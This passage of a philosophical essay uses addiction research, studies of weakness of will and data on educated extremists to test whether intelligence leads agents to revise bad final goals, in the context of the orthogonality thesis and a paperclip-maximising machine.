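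Strohmaier and Messerli note that a model with changing tastes is usually more general than one with fixed tastes, so Stigler and Becker cannot defend their view by its generality alone. Stigler and Becker can say that their model is simpler, but they have to add a hidden commodity, such as euphoria, and assumptions about how strongly people want it. Bradley objects that these additions may be as arbitrary as the changes of taste they replace. Both objections are fair, but they concern which model is preferable and do not establish whether any particular person's tastes changed.

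That requires evidence beyond how people spend their time. A researcher could test Anna's and Beth's skill, for example by asking them to pick out a returning theme in an unfamiliar symphony. If Anna has become much better at this and Beth has not, Stigler and Becker's explanation works for Anna but not for Beth. Knowledge of the brain can also help. Strohmaier and Messerli argue that if preferences are states of the brain, it would be surprising if heroin, which interferes with the brain's normal workings, never altered them directly. They expect the same of childhood development and pregnancy.

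Another test is to give people facts that bear on their reasons. A man who wanted a fruit only for its taste stops wanting it when he learns it is sour. If a woman says she runs marathons for her health, but keeps running them after several doctors have told her they are damaging her heart, she probably wants more than health from them. The test works only if she believes the doctors, because she would also keep running if she doubted them.

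The example of the two listeners suggests also asking people about a change before it happens. If Anna knew what was coming, she would welcome it, because it raises her utility from 3.54 to 7.07 by a standard that never changes. But the early Beth would prefer to stay as she was, because spending eight hours a week on music would give her a utility of only 2.83 by her original tastes. A person who correctly foresees a change in herself and dreads it is therefore more likely to be losing an end than learning a better means. Many people cannot foresee such changes, and the answers of those who can are only as reliable as their knowledge of what they want.

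Someone could have put this question to the sand counter while she was still counting, by asking how she would feel about stopping and becoming a nurse. If she had said she wouldn't mind as long as people were still pleased with her, the sceptic would probably be right about her. If the thought of leaving the sand uncounted had distressed her, and no longer does, she seems to have lost a final end.

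## When judgement condemns a drive, which one wins?

A person can decide that a goal is not worth having and still pursue it. Häggström compared a machine with one fixed goal to a heroin addict who robs his poor old mother of her welfare money to buy the next dose. He described the machine as having a kind of resolution, because it "knows what it wants". If the comparison is right, we would expect the addict to approve of wanting heroin and to keep choosing it whatever he stands to lose.

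### The addict who wishes he did not want heroin

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt asked what an addict might think of his own craving. The craving is a first-order desire, a desire to do or have something. People also have second-order desires, which are about their own desires. Frankfurt was most interested in the second-order volition, the wish that a particular desire should be the one that moves a person to act. A doctor who treats addicts would have a second-order desire without a second-order volition if he wanted to feel a craving for heroin, to understand his patients, but did not want the craving to make him take the drug.

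Frankfurt imagined addicts who have the same craving but differ in what they think of it. The unwilling addict also wants to stop, and he wants that desire to win. He takes the drug anyway, and can say without contradiction that "a force other than his own" moved him. The willing addict is pleased with his craving, and according to *Frankfurt's Theory*, a summary of Frankfurt's paper, he would do whatever was necessary to get it back if he began to lose it. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires wins.

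Häggström's argument depends on the addict being willing, because a willing addict protects his craving much as the paperclip maker protects its goal. An unwilling addict wants both to take heroin and to stop. He would prefer to stop but has failed. We can't tell from the robbery which kind of addict the thief is, since an unwilling addict might also rob his mother and despise himself afterwards. If we defined people's goals by what they act to achieve, as Häggström does for machines, we would lose this distinction, because both addicts act to get heroin.

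Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu have argued that many real addicts take drugs willingly. In *Addiction and autonomy* (2023), Edmund Henden accepts that many probably do, but he does not think this makes their choice fully their own. Many addicts use drugs to cope with painful emotions they have trouble managing. Henden argues that over time this can change their values, so that the drug's effect on their feelings becomes central to their idea of a good life. If so, some willing addicts once judged that they should not take the drug, and their drug use changed that judgement.

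A critic of Frankfurt could raise the same worry about ordinary appetites. *The notion of free will and its ethical relevance for decision-making capacity* gives the example of someone who believes that one ice cream a week is permissible and, after a week without any, approves of wanting one now. Hunger, an urge for sugar and happy childhood memories may have produced both the desire and the approval. The paper replies that a desire can have a cause and still be free. That may be right about freedom, but it does not show whether the person's judgement was independent of the appetite it approved.

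### Acting against one's judgement, or changing it

The unwilling addict is an extreme case of weakness of will, which puzzled the philosopher Donald Davidson. In a 1970 essay he set out three claims that all seem true:

1. If a person wants to do one thing more than another, and believes she is free to do either, she will do the first if she intentionally does either.
2. If she judges that one thing would be better than another, she wants to do it more.
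3. People sometimes intentionally do one thing while judging that something else would be better.

The first two claims together appear to rule out the third. Davidson's solution was to distinguish a judgement about what a person's reasons, taken together, support from the unconditional verdict that goes with action. He thought a person could make the first without reaching the second, just as a juror can agree that the evidence points to guilt and still not vote to convict. *Vaccine Refusal*, which applies his account to medical decisions, gives the example of Mr O, who thinks he ought to give up smoking, decides that it would be better not to have this cigarette, and smokes it. Mr O's decision is a judgement of the first kind. He has a reason to smoke, but no reason for letting it outweigh his better ones. He is irrational, and he cannot fully make sense of what he did.

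The philosopher Richard Holton thinks that by weakness of will people usually mean revising a resolution too readily, rather than acting against one's judgement. On his account, a resolution is an intention that someone forms in advance in order to hold out against desires she expects to have. A man who thinks he should stop smoking but has never resolved to acts against his judgement when he smokes, but he isn't weak-willed in this sense. A woman who resolved on Monday to stop, and who persuades herself at a party on Friday that one cigarette will do no harm, is weak-willed even though she acts on what she now thinks best. Holton believes that temptation often works like this, by changing a person's judgement until it agrees with the drive.

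Holton concludes that people keep resolutions largely by refusing to reconsider them. This complicates the view of Müller and Cannon, who treat the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing as something that frees people from the goals they happen to have. The woman at the party would have done better to ask that question on Monday, when no cigarettes were in sight, than at the party.

### Wanting something without liking it

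An addict's craving can also grow while his pleasure in the drug does not. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found the first evidence for this in rats. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, as human babies do. In one experiment, Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if they had not been fed by tube, but they still licked their lips at sugar. In another experiment, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein made rats eat more by stimulating part of the brain with an electrode, but the rats showed no sign of liking the food more.

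Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system oversensitive, so that the sight of a needle or a familiar street corner provokes stronger and stronger wanting, though the drug brings no more pleasure, and perhaps less. An experiment on five former heroin addicts, which Richard Lamb and colleagues published in 1991, supports the idea. The men could earn an injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times. They kept pressing for a dose of morphine so low that they rated its effects no differently from a placebo's, but they did not keep pressing for the placebo. The sample was very small, but if the result holds generally, it is a problem for Stigler and Becker's model, in which a user takes heroin only for the euphoria.

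The psychologist Gene Heyman (2013) objected in *Addiction and Choice* to the broader idea that brain changes make drug use compulsive. He wrote that nobody had shown that drug-induced brain changes lead to compulsive use, or even that they accompany a stronger preference for the drug. In one experiment, rats chose water sweetened with saccharin over cocaine, although they had already taken three or four times as much cocaine as rats in a well-known study that had found changes in brain cells. Berridge and Robinson's theory is compatible with this result, since an addict can strongly crave a drug and still choose a more attractive alternative.

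### Why a good decision may not last until Friday

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains many broken resolutions by the way people and other animals value rewards they have to wait for. On his account, the present value $V$ of a reward is

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

Here $A$ is the value of the reward when it arrives, $D$ is the delay, and $k$ measures how steeply the person discounts delayed rewards. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting.

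Suppose an evening of heavy drinking is worth 40 to a man, and being well for his daughter's birthday party three days later is worth 100. He cannot have both. If his discount rate $k$ is 1 per day and the evening is $d$ days away, the drinking is worth $40/(1+d)$ to him now and the party $100/(4+d)$.

| Days until the evening | Value of drinking | Value of the party |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
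| 3 | 10.0 | 14.3 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0 | 40.0 | 25.0 |

Ten days before the evening, he values the party about twice as much as the drinking and can sincerely promise to stay sober. One day before, he is indifferent, and on the evening itself he prefers to drink. He has learned nothing new, and he loves his daughter no less. Economists have more often assumed exponential discounting, $V = Ae^{-rD}$, where $r$ is a constant rate. Under that assumption his preference would not reverse, because the ratio of the drinking's value to the party's is $0.4e^{3r}$ however far away the evening is.

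Kris Kirby, Nancy Petry and Warren Bickel found in 1999 that heroin addicts discounted delayed money about twice as steeply as people who did not use drugs. They could not tell from this comparison whether impatient people are more likely to take up heroin or heroin makes people impatient.

### Addicts who stop

In 1966 a court in Austin, Texas, fined Leroy Powell $20 for being drunk in public. He appealed, and a psychiatrist testified that he was "powerless not to drink". Sally Satel and Scott Lilienfeld report in *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy* that Powell testified he had taken one drink that morning, which his lawyer gave him, and had stopped there because he had to be in court. One morning is weak evidence about a life of drinking, but it suggests that his desire to drink could give way to other concerns.

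The best-known evidence on a larger scale comes from the American war in Vietnam. By 1971 heroin there was so cheap and pure that most soldiers who used it smoked or sniffed it. The army began testing every man's urine before he went home, and kept those who tested positive about two weeks longer to come off the drug. The sociologist Lee Robins then followed up a random sample of 450 men who had returned that September, and another 450 who had tested positive. *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) reports that 34% of the random sample had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20% had shown signs of dependence. In their first 8 to 12 months at home, 10% used heroin and just under 1% became addicted again, a figure that urine tests confirmed. *Vietnam Veterans Three Years After Vietnam* describes 617 interviews that Robins's team carried out three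 years after the men's return, when about 2% of them were addicted.

Those percentages refer to all the soldiers, including the majority who never took heroin. Among men who had been dependent in Vietnam, 95% were free of dependence after one year, 88% after three and 96% after 24, according to *Quitting Drugs* (Heyman, 2013). Most of the veterans said heroin was easy to get where they lived. The main reasons they gave for avoiding it were fear of addiction, of damage to their health and of arrest, and the strong disapproval of family and friends.

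Their circumstances had also changed. In Vietnam a day's supply of pure heroin cost about $6, whereas a street bag in the United States cost $20 and was only about a tenth heroin, so injecting was the efficient way to use it. The veterans kept using cannabis at much the same rate, and their drinking rose as heroin use fell. By their third year at home, more than a third of them had serious trouble with alcohol, and this was most common among the men who had used heroin. The men clearly responded to reasons, but many of those reasons were practical, such as price. Some may still have wanted to be intoxicated and found a cheaper and more respectable way to do it.

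Heyman looked for the same pattern among Americans in general, using four national surveys of about 8,000 to 43,000 people each. The interviewers asked about symptoms such as taking more of a drug than intended, or failing to stop after vowing to. In the three later surveys, 76% to 83% of people who had once been dependent on an illegal drug no longer were. Most had probably never had treatment, since at most 16% of those dependent at the time of one survey were receiving any. Addicts often say they stopped to be better parents, to make their own parents proud or to avoid embarrassing their families further. Worries about money and the law also play a part.

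Half the people who became dependent on cocaine had stopped using it at harmful levels within four years. For marijuana it took six years, for alcohol 16 and for cigarettes about 30. "Stopped" here means having no more than two of the seven symptoms of dependence in the past year, so some of these people still used the drug. People took longest to stop using the legal drugs, which fits the idea that trouble with the law helps people stop, although legal and illegal drugs differ in many other ways.

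Experiments that pay addicts to abstain test the strength of a craving more directly. In 1994 Stephen Higgins and colleagues reported a trial with 40 people in treatment for cocaine dependence. Half of them could earn vouchers for goods by giving urine samples free of cocaine. That half stayed continuously abstinent for about 12 weeks on average, compared with six weeks for the others. Such experiments use vouchers instead of cash partly because a heroin user as single-minded as the paperclip maker might also abstain for money he could spend on heroin. The benefit usually shrinks after the vouchers stop, as one would expect if they gave people a stronger reason to abstain without removing the craving.

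### Are those who go on using different?

A defender of Häggström could reply that people who stop were never addicts of the kind he had in mind, and that Heyman's surveys mix heavy users who could always have stopped with a smaller group who cannot. About 5% of people who became dependent on cocaine were still heavy users well into their forties. Among the veterans, the men most likely to become addicted again had used opiates before the war and had injected heroin in Vietnam. Only 6% of those dependent in Vietnam went into treatment, and nearly 70% of the treated men relapsed within a year, compared with fewer than 12% of the rest.

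The surveys may also have missed many of the worst cases, who die young, go to prison or avoid interviewers. Heyman calculated that if the surveys had missed one addict for every four they counted, and none of those missed had stopped, the proportion in remission would fall from about 80% to 64%. It would fall to 20% only if they had missed three addicts for every one they counted. About one American adult in ten would then have become addicted to an illegal drug at some point, and most of them would still be addicted.

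Heyman's main argument against two kinds of addict concerns the rate at which people stop. If $t$ is the number of years since someone became dependent, the proportion who have stopped closely follows

$$R(t) = a(1 - e^{-rt})$$

where $a$ is the proportion who will ever stop and $r$ is the rate. For cocaine, $a$ is about 0.98 and $r$ about 0.17, which means that roughly 16% of those still dependent stop each year, however long they have been using it. If the population contained one group who stopped easily and another who hardly ever did, the easy cases would leave first and the yearly rate would fall. Heyman found no such fall.

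The test is weaker than it looks, because it missed a mixture in Heyman's own figures. Among Americans dependent on cocaine, the rate $r$ was 0.21 for white people and 0.09 for Black people, yet the combined figures fit a single constant rate almost perfectly. A small group with a very low chance of stopping could therefore also go undetected. Heyman reports that people are less likely to stop if they have other psychiatric or medical problems, are unmarried, or have little money or schooling.

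A few addicts may come close to Häggström's paperclip maker, but they are poor examples of what intelligence does with a fixed goal. If poverty and illness help to keep them using, some of them probably have less in their lives that could compete with the drug. The paperclip maker would keep its goal even if it had every other advantage.

### What ethics professors eat

If moral reflection can overcome appetites, people who reflect on ethics for a living should find it easier than most to resist theirs. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, tested this with a survey of 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. An earlier version of the paper, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), includes their results on eating the meat of mammals:

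| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating it as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they never ate it | 27% | 20% | 13% |

Schwitzgebel and Rust concluded that ethicists did not behave significantly better than both comparison groups on any of the issues they studied. Ethicists' judgements about meat did go with a difference in behaviour, however. Of those who rated eating meat as bad, 27% had eaten it at their last evening meal, against 52% of the other ethicists. The survey could not establish which came first, since a professor who already disliked meat might find the case against it easier to accept. People also understated how much meat they ate. Among those who said they ate it once a week, 21% had eaten it at their last evening meal, when about 14% would be expected at most.

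On other matters, judgement seemed to make almost no difference to behaviour. Sixty per cent of ethicists thought it bad not to be registered as an organ donor, compared with 42% of professors outside philosophy, but almost the same proportions, 68% and 69%, had the donor symbol on their driving licences. Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent the professors three emails that appeared to come from students. Those who thought it wrong to neglect such emails answered 63% of them, and the others answered 61%. Of 122 people who claimed to answer every student, only 31% replied to all three. The missed replies may be due to forgetfulness more than temptation, but they illustrate how little effect a sincere opinion can have without a habit to support it.

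In 2019 Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on most issues. The exception was vegetarianism, where they held stricter views and said they ate less meat.

Professors may have settled their habits long ago, so Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer studied students in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. The meat group read a ten-page argument for vegetarianism, talked about it for 50 minutes and could watch a video with scenes from factory farms. Cokelet and Singer, who is famous for defending vegetarianism, expected these students to buy less meat afterwards. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect.

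The campus dining system supplied receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 in both groups contained meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45% in the group that had discussed meat and stayed at 52% in the other. The drop lasted at least several weeks. It came from many students buying slightly less meat, and only one student appeared to become vegetarian. A second measure, based on $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, found no difference, with only 10% of each group choosing a meal without meat or fish. However, two-thirds of the vouchers went unused.

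In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), a follow-up with 730 students, Schwitzgebel and colleagues again found that meat purchases fell, though they had receipts for only 113 students, according to the research group Faunalytics. When students had the chance to pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, 39% did, and 85% of those said they kept the pledge. The share who pledged ranged from none in some discussion groups to 81% in another. In a separate experiment, Andrew Jalil and colleagues found that students bought less meat after a 50-minute talk, mainly about meat's effects on climate and health, and later reported that the reduction had lasted three years.

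Judgement may not fully explain the change. In the 2020 study, students' opinion of factory farming correlated only weakly (−0.13) with what they bought afterwards. Every teaching assistant who led a meat discussion was a vegetarian. The students may have followed the argument, felt disgust at the video, or found that people they liked did without meat. Still, a few hours of study changed how students responded to an appetite they faced several times a week, and the change was measured from receipts, so students could not misreport it to flatter themselves.

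### Winning before the temptation arrives

In most of these cases people did not overpower a craving directly. The soldiers went home to a place where heroin was expensive and their families disapproved. In 2017 the psychologists Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht reported a study of 159 students, whom they had asked several times a day for a week what temptations they met and how hard they resisted. By the end of the term, students who had met fewer temptations were closer to their goals, but how hard they had resisted made no difference.

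Ainslie suggests another method, treating each choice as a precedent. The man with the party to attend prefers drinking to staying sober on the evening itself, by 40 to 25. Suppose he faces the same choice every week and believes he will do every time whatever he does tonight. He is then choosing between two series of rewards. Over eight weeks drinking still wins narrowly, by 53.7 to 53.4, but over nine weeks staying sober wins by 55.1 to 54.4. This is why a rule such as "never on a weekday" can be easier to keep than a decision to drink less. It is also why an exception is dangerous, since it gives him evidence that he won't keep the rule.

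People can also remove the choice in advance, for example by leaving their bank card with a sister or taking a drug that dulls the craving. In a trial that Scott Halpern and colleagues published in 2015, smokers could join a programme that paid them for stopping, or one in which they also deposited $150 of their own money and lost it if they went back to smoking. Ninety per cent of those offered the plain reward accepted, but only 14% of those offered the deposit did. Six months later, 15.7% of everyone offered rewards had stopped, compared with 10.2% of those offered deposits and 6% of those given only the usual help. Most people will not bind themselves in this way, but among those willing to accept either programme, the deposit worked better.

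An animal can restrict its own later choices without reflecting on its goals. In a 1972 experiment by Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green, pigeons that could peck for a little food at once or more food later took the little food. When the birds had an earlier chance to rule out the immediate option, they often did. They did so because they preferred the larger meal while both were some way off, not because they had judged their greed to be wrong.

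People who bind themselves are preserving their goals, rather like the paperclip maker. A man who hands over his bank card on Monday expects to want something different on Friday, and he prevents the change because it would be bad by Monday's standards. He may have reached Monday's view by careful reflection, as Müller and Cannon would hope, but to make it last he has to stop himself from revising it.

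## Do intelligence and education keep people from fanatical goals?

Most of the people in the previous section struggled to live up to their goals, whereas fanatics live up to goals that other people wish they would reconsider. If general intelligence led people to examine their goals and give up the bad ones, fanatics should be rare among intelligent, well-educated people.

### Evil goals, odd goals and unexamined goals

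Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. It begins with scientists and mathematicians because people think of them as typical examples of intelligent people. Their politics and morals vary widely. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer leaned left and the mathematician John von Neumann leaned right, while Charles Darwin was humane and Isaac Newton vindictive. Armstrong also names four men as examples of real evil. Oswald Teichmüller, a brilliant mathematician, led a student boycott of a Jewish professor's lectures in Göttingen in 1933. Philipp Lenard won the Nobel Prize in physics and campaigned against Einstein's "Jewish physics". Ted Kaczynski, who had taught mathematics at Berkeley, killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs. Shirō Ishii, an army doctor, ran laboratories in Manchuria where his staff infected living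 prisoners with plague and cut them open.

These men had evil goals, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that intelligence brings moral insight and the will to act on it. Andrew Wiles, whom a LessWrong commenter listed beside Hitler and a Buddhist seeking nirvana, had an odd goal but not an evil one. He worked for years on Fermat's last theorem and harmed nobody, so his case shows only that human aims vary widely. A goal can also be ordinary but unexamined, as when a lawyer works for decades to become a partner without asking why she wants to. Her case is a problem for Müller and Cannon only if they expect general intelligence to make people reflect, and not just to make them able to.

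The same commenter mentioned Danyal Hussein, who murdered two sisters in a London park in 2020 after promising a demon in writing that he would sacrifice women in return for a lottery jackpot. His goal, money, was common, but his belief about how to get it was bizarre. Someone with the same goal and sounder beliefs would not have killed for it, so the case tells us little about the range of final goals. Lenard's case is harder to classify, because he hated Jews and also believed false things about them, and it is not clear which came first. His skill at testing claims about cathode rays did not lead him to test his claims about Jews.

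We need to know how often gifted people take up terrible goals and whether they do so less often than others, but we can't learn that from a handful of names. Armstrong grants that many scientists simply share their society's attitudes, and that few have been in a position to do great evil.

### Why so many engineers?

Gambetta and Hertog (2009), in *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, collected the names of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. They were able to determine the education of 284, of whom 196, or 69%, had been to university, compared with about 12% of young people in the Arab world in the 1980s. Even if none of the other 120 had been to university, the share in the sample would be 48.5%.

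The subjects these men had studied were more surprising. Of the 178 whose subject is known, 78 had studied engineering and 34 Islamic studies. If they had chosen subjects as other male students in their countries did, about 18% would have been engineers, but 44% were. Gambetta and Hertog then looked at other movements:

| Group | Former students whose subject is known | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Violent Islamists in the Muslim world | 178 | 78 (44%) |
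| Violent Islamists in the West | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| Far-right extremists in Germany and Austria | 29 | 6 (21%) |
| Non-Islamist Palestinian militants | 93 | 10 (11%) |
| Anarchists, 19th and 20th centuries | 54 | 6 (11%) |
| Far-left extremists in Italy | 16 | 1 (6%) |
| Red Army Faction, West Germany | 17 | 0 |

Some of these groups are very small, but the pattern held when Gambetta and Hertog gathered more data. In an interview with Good Authority about their 2016 book, *Engineers of Jihad*, they said that engineers were almost absent from the far left but had a significant presence on the far right in Germany, Russia and the United States. The far left had many graduates, mainly in law, the humanities and the social sciences.

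Gambetta and Hertog argue that the need for bomb-makers does not explain why engineers turn up so often in terrorist groups, because a few specialists usually make the bombs, and many of the engineers in the Palestinian movement Hamas held management posts with no technical duties. Friendship networks do not explain it either. An engineering student may well recruit his classmates, which could by chance produce a cluster of engineers in one place, but engineers turned up in groups that had grown independently in North Africa, Palestine and South East Asia.

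They prefer an explanation that combines two causes, the first of which is frustrated ambition. Engineering was among the hardest subjects to get into in the Middle East, and governments told engineers that they would lead their countries into the modern world. After the oil price collapsed in the 1980s, many could not find suitable work and saw jobs going to people with connections. Evidence from Saudi Arabia supports this explanation. Engineers were in demand there, and only two of the 20 Saudi militants whose subject is known were engineers.

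The second explanation is a cast of mind. Gambetta and Hertog suggest that engineering appeals to people who dislike ambiguity and want clear answers, and that such people are drawn to movements that promise a strict social order. In a 1984 survey of American professors, 46% of the male engineers were both conservative and religious, compared with 11% of the male social scientists. Engineering students also had the highest share in an earlier survey, so the subject probably attracts such people more than it produces them. The evidence from outside the United States is weaker. In a survey of 16 mostly Western countries, engineers were no more religious than other graduates and not significantly further to the right, although 13.9% of them were both religious and right-wing, compared with the 9.4% expected by chance.

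Doctors and scientists are a useful comparison for engineers, because they too had passed demanding entrance requirements and many faced the same poor prospects. In the non-violent Islamist groups that Gambetta and Hertog examined, people with degrees in medicine, pharmacology or science outnumbered engineers by 88 to 59. In the violent groups, engineers outnumbered them by 78 to 23. So academic ability did not keep people out of violent movements, but it does not seem to have drawn them in either. Differences of temperament between equally able people appear to have mattered more. Only a tiny proportion of all engineers took up violence.

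### How recruiters make a movement look clever

In *Engineers of jihad* (2016), Gambetta and Hertog also ask whether the typical extremist's traits reflect who wants to join or whom the groups choose to take. In a 2005 model by the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, a group chooses the ablest of its volunteers, so it could have educated members even if education makes people less likely to volunteer.

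Suppose a country has a million adults, of whom 100,000 are graduates. If one in 2,000 graduates and one in 1,000 non-graduates volunteer for a violent movement, it gets 50 graduate volunteers and 900 others. The movement needs only 60 people and prefers graduates, so it accepts 40 of them and 20 of the rest. Two-thirds of its members are now graduates, although graduates were half as likely as others to volunteer. A researcher who saw only the members might wrongly conclude that education makes people fanatical.

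Some extremist recruiters look for people who are both intelligent and obedient. Gambetta and Hertog report that al-Qaeda's "constitution" from the late 1980s said members should ideally have a college degree, and that a training manual asked for patience, intelligence, discipline and obedience. According to a British intelligence dossier, recruiters on campuses looked for young people who were "very inquisitive but less challenging". If that is right, they favoured people who would think hard about how to carry out an order but not about whether to obey it, so their recruits were not a representative sample of intelligent people.

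Among Islamists who plotted attacks in the West, at most one in eight was known to have been to university, and some had a criminal past. Gambetta and Hertog attribute the low share of graduates to their better prospects in rich countries. Small cells that formed among friends may also have had less chance to select their members. Foreigners who joined the Islamic State had more schooling. In 2016 the World Bank analysed leaked entry forms for 3,803 of them and found that about a quarter had been to university.

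The leaders of the Nazi killing squads were highly educated. The SS sent four of these squads, the Einsatzgruppen, into the Soviet Union behind the German army in 1941, and they shot hundreds of thousands of people, most of them Jews. Nine of the 17 leaders of one squad had doctorates, and Otto Rasch, who commanded another, had two. The historian Michael Wildt studied 221 leading officials of the SS security office that ran the squads and found that about two-thirds had been to university and about a third had a doctorate.

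Selection explains much of this. The SS security service deliberately recruited ambitious young graduates, especially lawyers, and then gave them command of the killing. Men from quite different backgrounds did much of the shooting elsewhere. Christopher Browning, another historian, described a police battalion of about 500 men from Hamburg, mostly middle-aged and working-class, who shot at least 38,000 Jews in Poland. Before their first massacre, the commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and only about a dozen stepped forward.

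The SS could hire only people who were willing to join, but this does not excuse its graduates, because very few of its educated officers refused what they later had to do. At Nuremberg the psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave an intelligence test to the leading Nazis on trial. Their average score was 128, and the lowest, that of the newspaper publisher Julius Streicher, was 106, above the population average of 100. High intelligence evidently does not prevent people from serving such a cause, although men who rise to the top of any large state are likely to be clever. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* raises a related possibility, that people with exploitative personalities may need some intelligence to act on them effectively. Ishii, for example, would not have been given a laboratory if he had been unintelligent.

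Surveys of the general public avoid the bias that arises when recruiters choose who joins a movement. In 2019 the psychologists Leor Zmigrod, Jason Rentfrow and Trevor Robbins reported testing how easily 1,047 people in Britain and the United States adapted when the rules of a task changed without warning. They also asked whether the participants would fight or die for their country, and the less flexible people were more willing to do both. In a review of 42 statistical studies published the same year, Gudrun Østby, Henrik Urdal and Kendra Dupuy concluded that more schooling generally goes with less political violence. Both findings fit the invented example, in which education discourages people from volunteering but the movement still fills with graduates. However, saying in a survey that one would die for one's country is very different from joining a terrorist group, and many respected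 soldiers would say the same.

### What goes with intelligence in ordinary people

Few people ever become fanatics, so the everyday connection between intelligence and values may be more informative. A group of economists added questions about values to the Gallup World Poll in 76 countries. They asked whether people would rather have money now or more of it later, for example, and how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros they would give to a good cause. They also asked people to rate their own ability at maths from 0 to 10, as a rough stand-in for cognitive skill. The table gives the difference in each trait that goes with a rating five points higher, allowing for country, age and sex:

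| Trait | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Trust in other people | 0.28 |
| Willingness to take risks | 0.23 |
| Altruism | 0.22 |
| Willingness to punish or take revenge | 0.20 |
| Willingness to return favours | 0.19 |
| Patience | 0.14 |

People who thought they were good at maths were more altruistic and more patient, and this was true in almost every country. The differences are small. An altruism score 0.22 standard deviations above the average would put someone ahead of about 59% of people. People who thought they were good at maths also described themselves as more vengeful, which counts against the idea that intelligence simply makes people better.

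Part of the pattern may come from how people fill in questionnaires. Someone who likes to give high ratings will claim to be good at maths and also trusting, generous and quick to take revenge. The strength of the links partly fits this explanation. Trust, which has the strongest link, is measured by a single rating, while patience, which has the weakest, is measured mostly by choices between sums of money.

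Burks and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, gave trainee truck drivers proper tests of cognitive skill. In one game, a player could cooperate or not after seeing what a partner had done. The trainees with better skills predicted other people's choices more accurately, and they were more inclined to reward cooperation and to withhold it from people who had not cooperated. They were also more likely to stay in a job when leaving early would cost them a lot. Burks and colleagues conclude that cognitive skill favours economic success, and cooperating with people who cooperate is often good business. The altruism in the international survey is harder to explain as good business, because a gift to charity brings nothing back.

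Studies of exploitative people directly test whether intelligence discourages bad goals. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples with a total of 10,313 participants. The "dark triad" is Machiavellianism (roughly, a taste for manipulating people), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance) and psychopathy (callous impulsiveness). The "evil genius" hypothesis holds that clever people can be nasty because they get away with it. A rival theory holds that less clever people become manipulative to compensate.

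O'Boyle and colleagues found support for neither. The average correlations with intelligence lay between 0.03 and −0.05, and a correlation of 0.05 accounts for 0.25% of the differences between people. Results varied somewhat by group; for example, Machiavellianism was very slightly associated with higher intelligence among students and with lower intelligence among other adults. Nearly all the samples were American or Canadian. Most participants also described their own personalities, so more intelligent manipulators may have hidden their vices better.

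The review also left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, because the researchers who coined the term "dark triad" meant it for people in ordinary life. People with a criminal record tend to score lower on intelligence tests, but this may not be because intelligence improves people's goals. Clever people may commit fewer crimes because they can get what they want lawfully, and those who do break the law may be better at avoiding arrest.

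### Is moral learning part of general learning?

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), the philosopher Peter Railton argues from the way children learn that intelligence and moral sensitivity are more closely connected than these correlations suggest. An infant depends on other people, so she has to predict them by working out what they want and believe. She has to trust people before she has proof that they deserve it, because an infant who trusted nobody would never discover who was reliable. By their second year, toddlers try to help a stranger who is struggling with a task, without being asked. By three or four, children across a range of cultures object to an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair.

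Adults keep learning from each other, and language works only because most speakers are sincere and helpful most of the time. Railton therefore counts the ability to cooperate as a basic faculty of learning, like perception and memory. He suggests there may be a "root connection" between responding well to evidence and responding well to what matters ethically. If so, it would be hard to remove the second ability from a highly intelligent agent without damaging the first.

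Railton cites research showing that psychopaths have serious problems paying attention, controlling their impulses and foreseeing the consequences of their actions, even for themselves. People with Machiavellian personalities may be intelligent and successful, but he argues that they live off a community of knowledge they could not have built. In experiments where one player can trust another with money, Machiavellian people are more likely to choose the selfish strategy that economic theory calls rational, and no known human community mostly plays that way. Brain imaging also suggests that moral judgement relies on the same regions that people use for remembering, imagining the future and reading other minds.

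This evidence is weaker than it looks. O'Boyle and colleagues found no general deficit of intelligence among ordinary people with psychopathic traits, so Railton's point about psychopaths may hold only for severe cases. The imaging shows that moral judgement draws on general abilities, such as imagining the future and reading other people's minds, but a swindler needs those abilities too. The argument about Machiavellians does not apply to most fanatics, who are not selfish. Members of a violent movement may trust each other with their lives, share what they have and die for the group. The SS officers could cooperate very well with each other. Railton notes this "dark side" of social learning, in which children come to favour people they see as members of their own group. If cooperation is what connects intelligence to ethics, intelligence may lead a person to treat ethically only those she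 cooperates with.

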